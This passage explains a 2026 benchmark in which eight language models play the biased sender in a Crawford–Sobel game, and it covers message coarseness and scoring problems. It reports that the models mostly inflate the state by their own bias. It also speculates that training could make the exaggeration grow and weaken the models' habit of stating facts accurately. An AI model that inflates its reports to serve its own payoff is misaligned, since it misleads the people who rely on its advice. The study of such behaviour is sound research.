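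The available vocabulary also affects whether players lie. Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters studied a game in which an informed player wants to hide whether the state is intermediate or high. When only precise messages were available, informed players often lied in the intermediate state and claimed that it was high. When they could be vague, they sent vague messages instead. Because they still reported the high state precisely, their vagueness revealed the intermediate state, but receivers failed to infer this. A theory in which any symbol can replace any other can't explain this shift from lies to vague messages.

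### Language models as biased advisers

Language models come with a shared vocabulary and habits for using it. *Truthful AI Advisors*, from June 2026, gave eight models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model received the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. Four were general instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3).

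The test used the same 200 random states at zero bias and four positive biases. Each prompt was neutral, asked the model to maximise its payoff, or stressed honesty. The next table gives normalised mutual information, calculated after sorting states and decoded actions into 20 bins. The model averages exclude Llama because it too often failed to follow the message format.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
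|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the state plus their bias, so at a bias of 0.12 the message for state 0.5 was about 0.62. They did not divide the states into a few intervals. Telling a model to maximize its payoff instead of being honest made hardly any difference.

The paper treats the fall from 0.96 to 0.82 as support for the prediction that bias reduces information. Some of the fall may be a measurement effect. A sender who adds a known constant to every state still reveals the state completely, but with 20 bins, a constant error of 0.005 in the decoded action would lower the measure from 1 to about 0.89. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between the models and the equilibrium.

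Whether the models were honest depends on the standard. The numbers they reported were false, but a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the state. In the terms of the human experiments, a model that adds its bias acts like a sender one level above honesty, since its message is the best reply to a receiver who believes it. At a bias of 0.12, a trusting receiver would take the model's ideal action and lose 0.0144, much less than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the message.

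The benchmark's own receiver was a statistical decoder that estimated the average state behind each message. This corrected for exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. They also had no reason to use a coarse code, since full revelation gives the sender a higher payoff than any partition when the receiver interprets the messages correctly. The results therefore don't show that the models would stay informative if vagueness gave them a higher payoff.

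### Can the models produce a coarse code?

In a further test, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64%. The four non-reasoning models almost never did.

This could reflect a calculation or a formula remembered from training data. To test whether the models were just following the hint, the researchers asked for two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave the true partition in 9 to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so its earlier success may have depended on being given the right number.

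Literal meaning also made the messages harder to score. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one line to all of these numbers, so it put "Interval 7" and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" on the same scale, as 7 and 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the decoder classified it as a two-interval sender with an information score of 0.17. A decoder that treated intervals as intervals raised the score to 0.54. The researchers then checked the wording directly, without a fitted decoder.

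### What training could do to the words

All eight models were fixed and received no payoffs to learn from, and the researchers fitted the decoder to messages they had already collected. The benchmark therefore measures the tendencies a model already has before the game, which would be the starting point for learning.

If the receiver always believes the message, adding the bias is already the best policy, so further training on payoff alone would give the sender no incentive to change. If the receiver learns to subtract the exaggeration, the exaggeration and the discount could keep rising, as in the earlier model of two gradient learners. If the model's habit of stating facts accurately acted like a lying cost, the exaggeration could stop growing at $b/k$. But training might also weaken that habit, which would lower $k$ and let the exaggeration grow further.

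Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording the difference between the reported number and the state throughout training, along with the receiver's reply to each number. A constant difference would mean that the numbers had kept a stable, if inflated, meaning, while a growing one would indicate that inflation was continuing. If many states came to share a number, the sender would be moving towards a coarse code, even if its messages still looked like precise statements of fact.
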